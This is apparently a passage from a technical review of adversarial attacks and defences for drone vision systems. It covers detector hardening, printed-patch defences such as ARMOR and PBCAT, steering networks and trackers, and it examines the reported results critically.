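Since training on OSFD and training on EBAD (50) leave detectors weak against different attacks, the team trained on both. With three quarters OSFD images and one quarter EBAD images, YOLOv3 scores 64.8 under EBAD (50), up from 53.5 with OSFD alone, and its score under OSFD barely drops. Each original photograph appears only once in the mixed set, so the gain doesn't come from extra data.

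Adding an attack to the training data predictably helps against that attack, so CAA, which neither part of the mix includes, is a better test. Under CAA (30), the mixed detector scores 69.6, compared with 65.1 after training on OSFD alone and 66.8 after EBAD (50) alone. For Faster R-CNN, the mix has almost no advantage, scoring 68.8 compared with 68.6 for EBAD (50) alone. Mixing looks like a sensible way to cover known attacks, but the evidence that it helps against unknown ones is weaker.

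Winter and colleagues attribute the benefit to combining an attack that affects location with one that affects labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because CAA also changes labels, yet using it in place of EBAD in the same mix raised the score under EBAD (50) only to 58.4. Much of the difference is probably because EBAD makes larger changes and was used in both training and testing.

Attacking only some of the training images, another possible way to protect clean accuracy, worked badly for CAA. When the share of attacked images fell from 100% to 25%, the CAA-trained YOLOv3 dropped from 53.0 to 23.0 under OSFD and regained only two points on clean images. OSFD training worked much better with fewer attacked images. At 25%, the detector still scored 64.1 under OSFD and 48.0 under EBAD (50).

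The team recommends attacking every image in the training set, but its scores on clean photographs are too uneven to show how much this lowers accuracy. With OSFD, those scores were 74.1, 71.8, 72.8 and 73.5 as the attacked share rose from 25% to 100%, so the detector trained on the most attacked images did better than two of the others. Differences of a point or two may be chance variation between training runs.

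### Why fine-tuning on clean images helps at all

As a control, the team also fine-tuned YOLOv3 on unattacked VOC2007 images (second row of the table). Its score under EBAD (10) still rose from 22.0 to 48.7. Training on OSFD images raised it to 73.6, so about half of the improvement needed no adversarial examples.

Winter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning narrows the gap between COCO, which the detector was trained on, and VOC2007, which they tested it on. The results under EBAD (10) partly fit this explanation, since the label score rose from 42.1 to 60.9 while the location score hardly moved. But a detector better suited to VOC2007 should also do better on clean VOC2007 images, and YOLOv3 scored 75.8 on them both before and after fine-tuning.

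Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes the detector's parameters, even on clean images, so attack images made for the original detector may be less effective afterwards. This would explain the control only if the team reused those images to attack the fine-tuned detectors.

### Did the team rebuild the attacks?

Winter and colleagues almost certainly tested the hardened detectors on attack images built against the original ones. They report using "the same set of attacks" for both and don't describe rebuilding them. Several scores also suggest reuse. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 gets 73.5 on clean images and 73.6 under EBAD (10), while the version trained on EBAD (50) gets 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under EBAD (10). A fresh attack on a hardened detector should lower its score, but old attack images can easily raise it because they resemble the training data more than clean photographs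 do.

A preliminary test by the same team shows how much this can matter. They tried an older attack, TOG, on two software versions of YOLOv3. On the version that TOG targeted, mAP fell from 78.7 to 1.9. On the other, it fell only from 75.8 to 59.5, even though that version had no defence. The team therefore dropped TOG and chose attacks that transfer better.

Because of that choice, part of the result still holds. Fine-tuning on clean images also changed the parameters, yet OSFD still cut that detector's score to 8.3. The rise from 8.3 to 69.1 therefore comes from training on OSFD images, not just from changed parameters. The detector trained on OSFD images has learned to handle them, including ones made from photographs it never saw in training.

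The figures therefore apply to an attacker who has the original model but not the hardened one. This could happen if a drone maker downloads a public detector and fine-tunes it privately. The figures don't cover adaptive attacks or measure what an attacker could do with the hardened model's parameters.

Earlier results suggest less protection in that case. Zhang and Wang, who rebuilt their training attacks for every batch, got much lower scores under attack on PASCAL VOC. The detectors and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but if Winter and colleagues used old attack images, that would help explain their far higher scores.

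### A newer detector as the alternative

Against this kind of attacker, switching to a newer detector can work better than hardening an old one. Winter and colleagues also attacked DINO, a newer detector built on transformers, a network design that relates distant parts of an image to each other. DINO had no adversarial training, and OSFD images made for Faster R-CNN cut its mAP by 15%, from 89.6 to about 76. The hardened YOLOv3 scored 69.8 under OSFD images also made for Faster R-CNN.

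Two things limit this comparison for drones. The DINO version tested uses a large backbone, which would strain a small onboard computer. The study also didn't test attacks built on DINO itself, so its resistance may reflect how different it is from the detectors used to make the attacks. OSFD images made on another detector with a transformer backbone cut DINO's mAP by 40%. Newer detectors can also be vulnerable. YOLOX, a later member of the YOLO family, lost 84% of its mAP to OSFD images made for YOLOv3.

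The study also doesn't test an attack designed only to make objects vanish, because the team found no recent one with public code. For a drone searching for people or avoiding vehicles, a missed object may be the most serious error. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, studied a similar problem by training YOLO detectors on attacks against the objectness score. Under such attacks, their method improved mAP by up to 21% on KITTI, a collection filmed from a car, and by up to 12% on traffic scenes from COCO. These gains are smaller than those in the table, and they again come from ground-level images, with older detectors.

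### Detectors trained on overhead images

Winter and colleagues leave open whether robustness learned on one collection of images survives a change of weather, light or camera. Moving from street photographs to aerial ones is a larger change than any of these. Objects look small from a drone, so a detector has less overall shape to use when an attack corrupts the fine detail. Adversarial training may therefore protect detectors less in aerial images, but confirming this requires testing on such images.

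Few such tests exist for detectors. None of those described here uses VisDrone or UAVDT, which are collections of drone footage, or DOTA, a large collection of overhead images. The closest work uses pictures taken from much higher up.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Object Detector with Consistency Regularization in Remote Sensing Images*, trained SSD, an older single-pass detector, on both clean and attacked overhead images. Earlier hardened detectors had lost accuracy on clean images, which the researchers attribute to clean and attacked images pulling the parameters in different directions. To avoid this loss, they designed their detector to adapt its filters to each image and trained it to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one. They report that it was more robust than earlier hardened detectors in tests on three datasets, including the 20-class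 DIOR.

*Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) attacks the label, box and confidence score together during training, and balances the loss across classes. It reports substantial mAP gains under PGD attacks on DIOR and PASCAL VOC, with high accuracy on clean images. Both studies suggest that adversarial training works on overhead images in principle, but neither measures how much it protects a detector viewing small, slanted objects from a drone at 60 metres.

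### Classifiers for drone images

There is more evidence on classifiers, which only have to label the whole image. In *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, Kose and Zhou (2025) trained ResNet-50, a standard network, to sort aerial images into earthquake, flood, fire and normal. They used 1,000 drone and satellite images per class and kept 400 in total for testing. For adversarial training, half of the images were clean and half were altered with PGD, using budgets of 4, 8 and 16 out of 255.

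Clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to 91%, a difference of nine test images. Under PGD, the original network scored between 21% and 31%, depending on the budget, step size and number of steps, while the hardened networks scored between 75% and 87%. At first glance, hardening greatly improves accuracy under PGD and only slightly reduces clean accuracy.

A strong white-box attack normally pushes an undefended classifier's accuracy far below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common classes, often close to zero. The undefended scores here were 21% to 31%, which suggests that the attack was weak. A weak attack would make the defence look more effective than it is. Some of the scores after adversarial training also can't be simple counts on 400 images, because 85.1% would mean 340.4 correct answers. They may be averages over several of the networks that Kose and Zhou trained, but the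 two researchers don't describe any averaging. The study supports the claim that adversarial training helps an aerial classifier against PGD, but its figures are a poor basis for predicting how much.

Raja, Njilla and Yuan (2022), cited by Kose and Zhou, attacked the network that a drone uses to inspect bridges and found that adversarial training reduced the misclassification of risky areas. Such errors could hide structural damage from an inspector, but they wouldn't change where the drone flies.

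In 2023, Lu and colleagues proposed an ensemble for drone images that combines the outputs of several different classifiers, using PGD in training. A change that fools one classifier may fail on the others, and the system can also reject an image that looks attacked. Chen and Chu (2024) review this work in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* and warn, citing earlier research, that combining weak defences does not necessarily produce a strong one. An ensemble also has to run several networks on each image, whereas adversarial training alone needs only one, which is one of its main advantages for a small drone.

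In the same review, Chen and Chu describe only two papers on adversarial training for ordinary cameras, both by Lu's group and both on classification. They also criticise aerial research for testing most defences on particular attacks or datasets, which makes the results hard to compare.

An earlier paper by the same pair, *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection* (Chen and Chu, 2023), doesn't help answer this question because it tested no neural network on adversarial examples. It proposed combining the results of a camera, an infrared sensor and radar, weighted according to the weather, with a human check at the end. The system found the target in nine of ten simulated missions, but the simulation drew each sensor's success rate under attack at random, within limits that depended on the weather.

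A shortage of labelled aerial images may partly explain the gap. *ARMOR* (2026) proposes a method for training aerial detectors with little data, but it targets printed patches.

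## Does it stop printed patches on objects seen from the air?

Training a detector on patches helps it find cars that carry them, but the strongest results for adversarial training come from ground-level photographs of people. The most thorough aerial evidence is for ARMOR, a substitute that takes less computation and trains on patches of random pixels instead of patches designed to fool the detector.

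### How much of the harm comes from the pattern?

As the earlier tests with random noise showed, a patch can hide a vehicle just by covering part of it. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, measured this on VisDrone with seven detectors small enough for a drone, using patches that covered 20% of each vehicle's bounding box. Of the vehicles the detectors found without a patch, a plain grey patch hid 53%, random pixels hid 55%, and an adversarial patch hid 84%. Covering the vehicle therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the adversarial patch's success.

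The share may be higher still for patches that an attacker could print and stick to a roof. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) used simulated aerial images and limited the patches to the colours of one printer, the size of a vehicle's flat panel and the detail a camera can pick up from altitude. On four detectors, these patches beat a control patch of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points. Printed versions had no detectable effect, although the test could not rule out a success rate of up to 13%.

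A hardened detector therefore has to recognise a partly covered car as well as resist the pattern on the patch.

### Adversarial training on patches, from the ground

*PBCAT*, a recent method, builds new patches throughout training. Each labelled object has a 50% chance of getting a patch at a random place inside its bounding box. The method divides the patch into 64 squares, measures how strongly the loss responds to each, and keeps the half with the strongest response. It then changes the pixels in those squares by up to 64/255, in whichever direction raises the loss. It also makes a faint adversarial change, of up to 4/255, to every pixel in the image.

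The team trained Faster R-CNN this way on COCO and tested it on photographs of people, using attacks built against the hardened detector. Under a patch attack, its average precision for people was 77.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 37.3 for the ordinary detector. Accuracy on images without an attack barely changed, at 95.4 compared with 96.2. The hardened detector also did better against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern, which it had not seen in training. It scored 60.2 and 56.4 against two such designs, while the ordinary detector scored below 1 on both.

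A detector trained on both patches and faint changes to the whole image scored 72.8 under the patch attack. An earlier method that trains only on the faint changes scored 56.1. A detector trained only on patches scored 35.4, slightly worse than one with no defence. Patch training alone may not have helped because the training patches changed each pixel by at most a quarter of the brightness range, while the test patch replaced the pixels altogether.

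Choosing the squares by their effect on the loss brought the score to the final 77.6, whereas choosing half of them at random gave 59.0. The program optimised the pixels in both versions, so the comparison tests only where the patch goes, not whether random pixels would have worked.

The benefit also varied widely between detectors. Under the patch attack, DN-DETR, which uses transformers, rose from 2.4 to 56.3, while FCOS, a single-pass detector, rose only from 53.9 to 58.0. The YOLO detectors common on drones are also single-pass, so their gain may be closer to that of FCOS, though one detector is weak evidence.

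Training on patched images of one kind of object may not protect other kinds either. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence with a detector trained on patched stop signs. On stop signs, the training cut one attack's success rate from 73% to 19%. On cars, it cut the success rates of two attacks from 91% to 61% and from 87% to 50%. On people, one attack stayed at about 68% and another rose from 59% to 65%. The tests used driving and everyday images, and the patches were made to fool the undefended detector, which should have made them easier for the trained one to resist. A drone operator who needs to find both people and cars would probably have to train on patched examples of both.

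### What ARMOR does instead

In *ARMOR*, Haoran Wang, Matthew Lau and colleagues first tried adversarial training by fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 aerial images. They found it highly unstable, with bad results in every setting, but didn't report the figures. They blame the shortage of data, a realistic constraint because someone has to label new images by hand for each camera position and altitude. But without the figures or the settings, we can't tell whether scarce data caused the failure. The two methods they cite for this test were also designed for faint changes across the whole image, so the failure is weak evidence about methods that train on patches, such as PBCAT.

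Their substitute builds on a theory about which changes to an image matter. Realistic images vary in a limited number of ways, and the set of images those variations can produce is called the data manifold. In principle, adversarial training that stays within this set should teach a detector to use the features that make a car a car. Doing this directly usually takes a generative model, which may need about 10,000 training images. ARMOR approximates it with the box labels that the detector needs anyway. Fine-tuning has three phases:

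1. The detector trains on ordinary images from the site, with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light.
2. It trains on images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black. In the middle of each box is a patch of random pixels, which changes on every pass through the data.
3. It trains on a mixture of the blacked-out images and the originals.

The third phase corrects a side effect of the second. A detector that has recently seen cars only against black can learn that anything not black is a car, and it then falsely reports many cars in ordinary images. The finished detector takes ordinary images and needs no extra processing.

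The main test used 843 frames from a fixed camera above a side street, part of the footage from Du and colleagues' attack. The first 780 frames were for training and the last 63 for testing. The detector was YOLOv3, already trained on overhead images of cars, and the team added the patches to the car roofs digitally. The table shows the average confidence for real cars and the average precision (AP) as the team added each part of the method. The team made the transfer patch using the detector before fine-tuning, and the adaptive patch using the fine-tuned detector.

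| Fine-tuning | Confidence, clean | Confidence, transfer patch | Confidence, adaptive patch | AP, clean | AP, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| With weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| With weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The same, then black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
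| Weather and random patches, then the mixture | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Random patches raise confidence under the adaptive patch from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding black backgrounds raises it further to 0.59. Removing the background therefore seems to matter more, although the team did not test it without random patches. The team also didn't test the full method with optimised adversarial patches, so the study shows that random patches are useful when data is scarce, but not that they work as well.

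Under adaptive patches, ARMOR had a confidence score of 0.62, while the other four defences scored between 0.14 and 0.30. One of the four was plain fine-tuning with weather. The other three were median smoothing, JPEG compression, and PAD, which tries to find and remove patches. These three had an easier test, because the patch they faced was built for the fine-tuned detector underneath them and not for the whole defence.

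The evidence for the theory is weaker than the evidence for the method. The team estimated how many independent ways the detector's internal features varied, and got 1.64 for ARMOR and 1.74 for the undefended detector. That difference is small compared with the spread within each estimate, which was more than 0.5. The undefended detector had also never trained on this street, so ordinary fine-tuning might account for the difference.

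### Does ARMOR find more cars, or give them higher scores?

Under the adaptive patch, ARMOR's confidence is more than four times that of fine-tuning with weather, but its average precision is only slightly higher (0.97 compared with 0.95).

For example, suppose an image contains two cars and a shed. One detector gives the cars scores of 0.16 and 0.12 and the shed 0.03, while another gives the cars 0.66 and 0.58 and the shed 0.20. AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Both detectors rank the cars above the shed, so both have an AP of 1.00. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, the first detector reports nothing and the second reports both cars. If the operator lowers the first detector's threshold to 0.1, it also reports both cars but not the shed.

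Most of ARMOR's gain over fine-tuning with weather comes from keeping the scores of patched cars above a fixed threshold. It is only slightly better at telling cars from everything else. The gain still matters to an operator who can't adjust the threshold or doesn't know when an attack is under way.

Lowering the threshold may be harder in practice than in the example. The weather-trained detector's scores under attack had a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so some cars probably scored close to zero. A threshold low enough to include them could cause many false alarms at a less familiar site. The test set is also small, with only 63 frames, and they come from the end of the same video as the training frames. Almost everything in the background had already appeared in the training frames, which makes a high AP easier to reach. A fairer comparison would choose the best threshold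 for each detector on one street and then test both on another.

The detector can also miss cars when its average confidence is above the 0.5 threshold. ARMOR's scores under the adaptive patch averaged 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars would have scored below 0.5.

The team also tried five changes to the adaptive attack. A different optimisation method made it weaker, leaving confidence at 0.66. Building the patch on ordinary images instead of the mixture lowered confidence to 0.57, and so did changing the form of the score that the attack tries to lower. Targeting the average score instead of the highest one lowered confidence to 0.52. The most effective change was to start the patch from random pixels instead of the transfer patch used originally, which lowered confidence to 0.48.

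That is just below the usual threshold, so the strongest attack probably hid about half the cars. The result is still better than the other defences achieved against the original attack. But the team seems to have tested each change separately, and a patch that combined the successful changes might be more effective.

### Drone footage, printed patches and moving cars

The side-street camera didn't move, so the tests in other settings are more relevant to drones. The table compares ARMOR with plain fine-tuning, using average confidence throughout.

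| Test | Patch | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked | ARMOR, clean | ARMOR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park from a moving drone | Digital, adaptive | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv11n, a much smaller detector | Digital, transfer | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Real cars on the side street | Printed, transfer | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | Printed, transfer | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

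The drone result is the most encouraging. ARMOR's confidence under an adaptive patch is higher than on the side street, even though the dataset has only 541 images and the camera's movement keeps changing the background. But *ARMOR* reports no average precision for this test, so a lower threshold might again close much of the gap.

YOLOv11n is a more plausible choice for a small drone than YOLOv3 because it has about 3 million parameters, compared with more than 60 million. The patch did not reduce the detection confidence of the ARMOR version of YOLOv11n, but it was made using YOLOv3 and did only modest damage even to the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

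The team tested a printed patch on a car roof. It cut the undefended detector's confidence to 0.01, so it still worked after printing. But this was the transfer patch, built without knowledge of ARMOR. The team did not print an adaptive patch, so the 0.75 applies to an attacker who has only the public detector. The same limit applies to patches laid on the ground around the car. ARMOR's confidence with those was 0.78, but the team used an existing transfer patch because building an adaptive one would have taken over 600 times as much computation as building a roof patch.

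In the motion-blur test with no attack, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for plain fine-tuning. The test used footage of three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a small space would have been dangerous. ARMOR probably did worse because it learns to rely on the car's own appearance, which blur changes while leaving the surroundings intact. Scores varied widely around 0.65, so the detector probably missed some unpatched cars. Blur is common in drone footage, so an operator who rarely faces attacks might lose more from this weakness than they gain from the defence.

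### Removing the patch before detection

Another approach cleans the image before detection and leaves the detector unchanged. Pathak and colleagues trained a small network to restore the part of a vehicle that a patch covers. They pasted ordinary textures, rather than adversarial patches, onto vehicles in VisDrone images and had the network reproduce the original picture. The network works with any detector.

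The restoring network reduced the average success rate of adversarial patches from 84% to 59% and added about 4% to the processing time, a small enough increase for a drone. The 59% is still higher than the 53% for a plain grey patch with no defence, so the network removed much of the pattern's effect but did not fully recover the covered vehicles. Pathak and colleagues also expect patterns unlike the training textures to get past the network.

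They built their patches with full access to the detectors, but report no attack on a detector and the restoring network together, so the 59% does not measure protection against an attacker who adapts to the defence. The physical evidence is a demonstration with 1:50 scale toy cars photographed from heights of 1 to 6 feet.

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead finds the patch and blacks it out. It looks for areas with little statistical connection to their surroundings, and for areas that respond differently when the image is compressed again. A general-purpose segmentation network then finds the patch's exact edges. On ground-level photographs of people, this raised Faster R-CNN's average precision under one printable patch from 50 to 85 and left accuracy on images without a patch almost unchanged.

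PAD did much worse from the air. In the ARMOR tests, average confidence with PAD was 0.48 even under a transfer patch. The team suggests that smooth patches blend in with things like construction sites. In one example, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had blacked out. Pathak and colleagues also trained their network to black out patches instead of restoring the vehicle, and found that this was not enough to protect the detectors.

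Speed is another obstacle. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on images of pedestrians and found that PAD took about 30 seconds per image. PAD resisted adaptive attacks fairly well, but in physical tests it sometimes mistook people for patches. *PatchBlock* (2026) uses a lighter version of the same statistical test and is meant to run in real time on small devices.

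Some patch finders also have to train on adversarial patches, so their results also depend on which patches are used. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch finders on a more varied collection. Against a pattern outside that collection, average precision rose from 4 to 71 with one of them, but only from 18 to 22 with another, Ad-YOLO.

Ad-YOLO is the closest of these to adversarial training, because it trains the detector itself to report patches as another class of object. When the PBCAT team rebuilt it on Faster R-CNN and attacked it adaptively, it scored 39.0, barely above the undefended detector's 37.3. A successor, Ad_YOLO+, trains on a patched dataset that includes drone images. According to *Robust Object Detection under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025), it made adaptive attacks less successful in AirSim, a drone simulator. In newer work, Bayer and colleagues train in repeated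 rounds, building new patches against each hardened detector and then retraining it.

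## Does it protect networks that steer by camera, follow a target or predict position?

Adversarial training gave steering networks little protection in early tests. For trackers, researchers have mostly trained a second network to clean each video frame before the tracker uses it. In the best result for position prediction, error fell by about 80%, but the defence relies on a component that an attacker may be able to fool.

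### DroNet, an early test on a drone network

In 2022, Tian and colleagues published what they believed to be the first study of attacks and defences for drones that use deep learning. As Marcello's slides describe it, they attacked DroNet by searching for the smallest image change that shifts its output by at least a chosen amount, τ:

minimise ‖δ‖² subject to ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≥ τ

The formula combines DroNet's steering angle and collision probability, so a shift of 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other counts as 0.5. The team trained the network normally, attacked it once, and retrained it on the resulting images to harden it. The table shows how often the attack reached its target.

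| Required shift (τ) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 99.93% | 98.45% | 93.66% | 89.15% |
| Adversarial training | 98.21% | 97.61% | 92.15% | 87.63% | 81.32% |

Adversarial training lowered the attack success rate by between 2 and 8 percentage points, while training time rose from 4.12 to 16.52 hours. The tests used DroNet's public image collections, which were taken at ground level from cars and bicycles in city streets rather than from drones.

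The method might do better than these figures suggest. The team retrained on a single stored set of attacks instead of building new ones as the network changed. The stored images were also mild, because the search looks for the smallest change that works. With τ at 0.25, for instance, the average shift was 0.28. A network can learn to resist such images and still fail when the change is slightly larger.

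The success rate is also a poor measure of robustness here, because there is no limit on how much the attacker can change the image. The rate could stay the same even if hardening forced the attacker to make changes twice as large. On the undefended network, the attacker changed the image by an average of 16% of its overall magnitude to reach a shift of 0.5. Comparing that figure before and after hardening would be a better test.

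A successful attack isn't always harmful. Hanfeld and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't control the direction of the error, so the attack might even improve the prediction. For example, if DroNet wrongly reports a clear path, a large shift in its output could correct the mistake.

### Why distillation's better score needs caution

Tian and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which trains a second network to copy the first one's outputs and some of its internal values. This is meant to make the second network's output less sensitive to small changes in the image. At τ = 0.25, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 99.93% to 61.24%, while adversarial training cut it to 97.61%. Distillation also took about half the training time.

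The 61.24% came from the best of four settings. The others gave 73.50%, 82.88% and 96.71%, so the result depends heavily on a weight that the designer has to choose.

Distillation may also have slowed the search without removing the weakness. The attack takes a fixed number of steps, each proportional to the gradient. If distillation makes the gradients smaller, the steps shrink too, and the search may end before it reaches τ. An attacker who suspects this can take larger steps. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already broken the original version of distillation, designed for classifiers, in 2017. Their result is a good reason to test a distilled steering network with several kinds of attack, although it doesn't prove that distillation fails for such networks.

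### The same pattern in car steering

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, ran a broader test on three networks that steer a car from a front camera. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering output by more than 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. They retrained each network five times, each time adding images from a different attack.

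Adversarial training helped against the weakest attack, which takes five gradient steps. Training on that attack cut its success rate from 59.2% to 39.3% on one network, from 31.8% to 12.0% on the second and from 16.2% to 5.8% on the third. The other four attacks still succeeded at least 89% of the time after every retraining. Even training a network on one of these four barely helped against that same attack. For example, one uses a separate network to generate the image changes, and its success rate on the first network went from 99.5% to 99.8% after training on it.

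However, the team let the generator change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit common in tests of adversarial training. Few training methods are likely to withstand changes that large. The study therefore shows that retraining failed against strong attacks with generous limits, but it does not show how well retraining works against strong attacks with tight limits.

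Deng and colleagues also tested distillation, using the same kind of training loss as Tian's team. Distillation cut the weakest attack's success on one network from about 60% to nearly 10%. It also helped against an attack that optimises each image separately, but not against the generator. The researchers explain that distillation smooths the network's gradients, whereas the generator learns which features affect steering, such as lane markings. Tian's team tested distillation only against a gradient search, so their 61.24% result may not apply to a generator.

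Attackers without access to the network did far worse. Even with no defence, attacks built on one steering network and used on another succeeded only about 4% of the time on average, and 30% at most. Keeping the model secret therefore protected these networks better than adversarial training did. This doesn't seem to hold for detectors, since attacks on them often transfer well.

### How an error in one frame carries into the next

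A tracker usually searches only part of each frame, a region centred on where it last found the target. Suppose the region is 255 pixels wide and an attacker pushes the predicted box 20 pixels further from a stationary target in every frame. After seven frames, the region is centred 140 pixels from the target, and the target's centre is outside it. Even if the attack then stops, the tracker is searching in the wrong place. On a real drone, the controller also turns the aircraft towards the false box, which tests on recorded video don't capture.

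*A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment* (2024), by Jia, Li and Yuan, reports tracking precision on drone footage, measured as the share of frames in which the predicted centre is within 20 pixels of the true one. On the UAVDT collection, precision was 0.82 without an attack and 0.24 when the researchers' own attack altered every frame after the first. If attacking half of the frames harmed only those frames, precision would be about 0.53. It was 0.37 when the attacked frames formed one continuous stretch, and 0.33 when they formed two. A weaker attack, Ad2Attack, showed almost no carry-over to unattacked frames, probably because the target usually stayed inside the search region.

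A defence for a tracker therefore has to keep each error small enough for the tracker to correct in the next frame. The tracker can tolerate an occasional poor bounding box, but a few in a row can make it lose the target permanently.

### Cleaning the frame before tracking

Jia and colleagues left the tracker unchanged and trained a separate network to rebuild each frame. This network trains on attacked frames, and its training loss compares the rebuilt frame with the clean original by their pixels, by the scores and boxes the tracker gives them, and by the features a standard image-recognition network extracts from them.

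The team gives several reasons for not using adversarial training on the tracker itself. It takes a lot of computation, it can lower accuracy on clean video, and suitable training attacks are complicated to make. These concerns are reasonable, but the team didn't test them. By the team's description, the two earlier trackers it cites use "adversarial learning" for other purposes, such as correcting an imbalance between target and background samples, so those trackers aren't evidence about training on attacked frames. The team's own defence also uses attacked frames, but to train the cleaning network rather than the tracker.

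The cleaning network was trained on both Ad2Attack and the team's own variant of it. Against these attacks, it restored precision to an average of 97.4% of its original value on three collections of drone footage. A second component, which detects attacks, caught 98.9% of those that substantially shifted the box, but also raised a false alarm on 4.23% of clean frames. At 30 frames per second, that averages more than one false alarm per second.

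The team's later defence compares features using the tracker's own backbone, which helps against attacks that corrupt those features directly. Under one such attack on UAVDT, precision was 0.50 with no defence, 0.71 with the earlier method and 0.75 with the later one. The most informative test used SPARK, an attack absent from the training data. SPARK cut precision on UAVDT from 0.82 to 0.31 and the defence restored it to 0.81, so the cleaning network had learned more than how to undo the attacks it was trained on.

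The defence also worked on two other trackers without retraining, though less consistently. Jia and colleagues don't describe any of the four attacks as targeting the tracker and the cleaning network together, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

They also ran the system on a drone's onboard computer while it tracked a runner and a scooter rider. The defence restored the tracking boxes under Ad2Attack but slowed the system from 40 to 12 frames per second. A scooter moving at 5 metres per second travels about 13 centimetres between frames at the higher frame rate and 42 centimetres at the lower one, so the tracker has to follow larger movements. The team expects optimisation could recover some of the speed. Adversarially training the tracker itself would avoid the delay.

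### AADN: adversarial training for the cleaning network

Researchers were late to apply adversarial training to trackers. *TrackPGD* (2024), which introduced an attack on transformer trackers, still listed it as possible future work.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, used it to train a cleaning network called AADN. For every batch, the program starts from random noise and takes one attack step against AADN and the tracker combined, raising both the classification loss and the box loss. It then updates AADN to lower the total loss on the attacked images, while keeping the tracker's parameters fixed. Because the attacks change as AADN learns, this is closer to the min-max method than Jia's approach is.

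The team tested AADN on everyday video rather than drone footage. The table shows results on the OTB100 collection under CSA, an attack that hides the target from the tracker and shrinks the predicted box. The success score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of frames where the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than a set threshold, averaged over all thresholds. Without an attack or a defence, the tracker scored 0.695.

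| Images attacked and defended | No defence | AADN, original attack | AADN, adaptive attack | AADN, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.672 |
| Search region only | 0.349 | 0.561 | 0.461 | 0.640 |
| Both | 0.324 | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.644 |

When the attacker altered both kinds of image, AADN recovered 63% of the score lost to the original attack. The recovery fell to 21% under an adaptive attack, for which the team retrained the attacker's generator against AADN and the tracker together.

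AADN worked much better when the attack altered only the template. This is probably because the tracker uses one template throughout the video, while an attack on the search region can add a new error in every frame. But an attacker who gains access to a drone's video after tracking has begun can alter only the search frames, where AADN is weaker.

AADN also made the tracker lose unattacked targets more often. On another collection, VOT2018, the tracker's failure score rose from 0.29 to 0.51 when AADN cleaned the search region. An operator would have to expect frequent attacks to accept the extra failures.

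In Wu and colleagues' test on a desktop graphics card, AADN increased processing time from 9.4 to 14.7 milliseconds per frame. Jia's cleaning network, which has a similar design, slowed the drone's onboard computer far more, so the desktop figure is a poor guide to AADN's processing speed on a drone.

### Trackers that skip part of their computation

Some recent drone trackers save time by skipping layers they don't need for a particular frame. A small component called a gate gives each layer a score, and the tracker runs the layer only if the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score is 0.51, a tiny change to the image can switch the layer off and abruptly change everything computed after it.

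Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, built an attack that flips these gates while changing each pixel by at most 2.5% of the brightness range. On six collections of drone footage, the attack cut the precision of a tracker called AVTrack from 80–86% to 12–18%. The first serious tracking error, an overlap below 0.5, also came much sooner, after an average of 71 frames instead of 744 on VisDrone footage.

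The team tested whether the gates were responsible by giving AVTrack attacked images but forcing it to run the layers it would have chosen for the clean versions. On one collection, its success score rose from 8.2 to 50.4 out of 100, compared with 65.0 without an attack. Most of the damage therefore came from running the wrong layers. A tracker with gates on only three layers lost less precision, but its precision still fell from 84% to 48% on the same collection.

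These results raise doubts about defences tested only on older attacks. Ad2Attack and CSA, two older attacks that Jia's team used, reduced AVTrack's precision on UAVDT only to 67% and 63%, while the new attack reduced it to 18%. Jia's team also says its training loss would need redesigning for some transformer trackers.

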